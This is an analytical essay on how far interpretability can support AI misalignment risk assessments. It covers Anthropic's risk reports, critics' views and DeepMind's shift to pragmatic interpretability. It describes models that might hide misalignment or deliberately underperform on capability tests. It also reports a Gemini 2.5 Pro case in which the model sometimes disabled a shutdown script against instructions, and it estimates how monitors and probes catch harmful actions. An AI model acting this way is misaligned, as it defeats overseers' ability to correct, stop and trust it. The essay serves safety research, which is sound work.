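Anthropic has seen misalignment in its models, so the probability of known misalignment is high. The company argues that the expected harm from this misalignment is low and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It argues mainly that unknown misalignment across a wide range of inputs is very unlikely.

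Interpretability could help most with this last probability. Anthropic supports its low estimate with experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models to be misaligned, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and an alignment assessment. These arguments depend heavily on the report's first claim, that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities (the ability to intentionally undermine oversight without detection). If the models can't hide misalignment well, failing to find it is evidence that they aren't misaligned.

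According to thezvi, the evidence for Anthropic's first claim is that the models do poorly on tests of whether they can reason without writing it down, keep things out of their written reasoning, disguise their actions and choose when to misbehave. A model with strong covert capabilities might recognize these tests and do badly on purpose. thezvi thinks the evidence from natural language autoencoders (NLAs) gives "some reassurance" about this. Anthropic acknowledges that if the first claim is false, many of its other claims fail too.

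This use of interpretability is relevant but small. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* goes through all eight claims and their supporting arguments without mentioning interpretability. The whole argument depends mostly on behavior, training and monitoring.

Anthropic's definition of misalignment would give interpretability a much larger role. Anthropic calls a computation misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it, for example, unethical or illegal. The company adds that this understanding might require "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist". Until such tools exist, it has to infer what a model computes largely from the model's behavior.

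Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) used similar kinds of evidence, including patterns of use, experience with earlier models, monitoring during training, and tests of abilities such as keeping secrets.

Outside reviewers have had limited opportunities to check such evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the August report, so they could assess Anthropic's reasoning but not check whether a reading of an activation was correct. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

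Anthropic gave METR more material for an earlier assessment, the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), including an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought Anthropic's report generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved some parts.

thezvi accepts several of Anthropic's claims but doubts that its monitoring would catch serious misbehavior. He points out that the company did not notice that Claude had internet access in about 141,000 test runs until events at OpenAI prompted it to look. Interpretability would not have been necessary to notice this, so better tools for reading activations would address only some of the weaknesses in the argument.

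### Can interpretability do more?

*The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, argues for speeding up interpretability research. Amodei wanted something like a brain scan for AI, which would be likely to detect a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He thought a full scan might take five to ten years to develop, while extremely capable AI systems might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei also argued that behavior alone may not settle whether a model is deceptive, because a deceptive model would try to hide it.

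Amodei's argument shows why such a scan would be valuable, but not that researchers can build one. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that they can. They compare AI models to complex systems such as brains and the weather, which people can't explain by tracing every part. They argue that an explanation short enough for a person to understand would have to leave out almost everything in a very large model. They recommend starting with patterns across many neurons instead of individual mechanisms.

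The number of active neurons in large models supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's case against complete explanations, but it is less relevant to narrower uses of interpretability. Researchers suppressed evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5 without explaining the rest of the model, with a method that fits the approach Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer.

Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, takes a position between these two. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that neither interpretability nor behavioral testing is likely to be highly reliable against very capable models. Interpretability methods make errors and miss things, so it is particularly hard to show that a model is not deceptive. He still thinks they are worth using alongside other safeguards, because several imperfect methods can catch problems that a single method would miss.

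In an interview the same year, quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda said he saw no realistic way to understand models well enough to give the "robust guarantees" that some people want. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, summarized Nanda's view by saying that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

People who defend full reverse-engineering have a good reason to want it, because a complete explanation could show that something is absent without relying on samples. Network A from the XOR example is small enough to show this. If t is the sum of its two inputs, its output is

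y = ReLU(t) − 2·ReLU(t − 1)

This is 0 when t is negative, rises to 1 at t = 1, and falls afterwards. The output therefore cannot exceed 1 on any input, whereas a test of 3,000 inputs could show this only for the inputs tested.

But the proof requires an account of the whole network. If an unexplained component could add as much as 0.2 to the output, we could prove only that the output never exceeds 1.2. If we knew nothing about the component, we could not prove any limit. In language models, the unexplained part is large, as the error nodes in attribution graphs show. "This model will not deceive" is also much harder to define precisely than "the output never exceeds 1".

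Barez and colleagues organize their survey around whether understanding models makes them safer. They regard interpretability as one methodology among many, and say it is unclear whether its current methods are suitable and sufficient for the serious failures that behavioral methods don't address well. They also discuss how interpretability could make things worse. A partial or incorrect explanation could create false confidence, methods could fail in deployment, attackers could exploit what researchers learn, and the work could take resources from other safety research.

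### The turn to near-term safety tasks

DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering. It would instead work on problems that seemed important for preparing for much more powerful AI, and measure progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests on current models that stand in for a longer-term goal. Nanda explained the change the following day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

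One of the team's reasons was that nearly complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach, while very powerful AI might arrive fairly soon. Another was that partial understanding had already been useful, as with evaluation awareness. The team also regretted spending much of 2024 reducing the reconstruction error of SAEs without knowing how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. It learned more from testing SAEs on practical tasks.

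The team recommends trying simple methods first, including ones that don't use a model's internals. In its example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a series of math problems and learned that it would be shut down before it could finish them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or comply with the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied, so they did not need to examine any activations.

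*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) objects that this strategy favors the wrong research. Researchers judge interpretability against methods that skip the extra work it requires, so projects survive if they beat those simpler methods, whether or not they produce understanding. It argues that NLAs fail by both standards, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to an explanation, and the verbalizer can invent the thoughts auditors are looking for.

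A commenter on DeepMind's announcement argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their discoveries would change the world, so asking researchers to justify their work by its expected effects could prevent major breakthroughs. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller improvements. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should pursue more ambitious work, though its members disagree about how many. But it thinks curiosity already draws too many people to basic research, so an additional researcher should probably choose a practical problem.

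The two views are easier to reconcile if researchers use tasks to check an explanation rather than to choose what to study. DeepMind's team reports that Jack Lindsey, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, does roughly this. He finds objective tasks useful for validating a result at the end, but not particularly helpful while exploring.

Anthropic's interpretability team also turned toward near-term safety tasks in December 2026. Lindsey's update on the team's priorities cites Mythos 5.2's improved ability to reason without writing out its steps.

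This change in models is the best argument that interpretability will matter more than its record so far suggests. Simple methods worked in the Gemini case because the written reasoning was informative. Anthropic's August risk report also relies on evidence that its models are bad at reasoning without writing it down. That report doesn't cover Mythos 5.2, and its argument would be weaker for a model that is better at unwritten reasoning.

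Suppose a model takes 100 harmful actions, and a monitor that reads its written reasoning catches 90 of them. A probe that catches half of the remaining actions adds 5 more. If a later model does more of its reasoning without writing it down, the monitor might catch only 40. The same probe would then add 30, making it six times as valuable without any improvement in the probe. But the number of harmful actions that neither catches would also rise, from 5 to 30.
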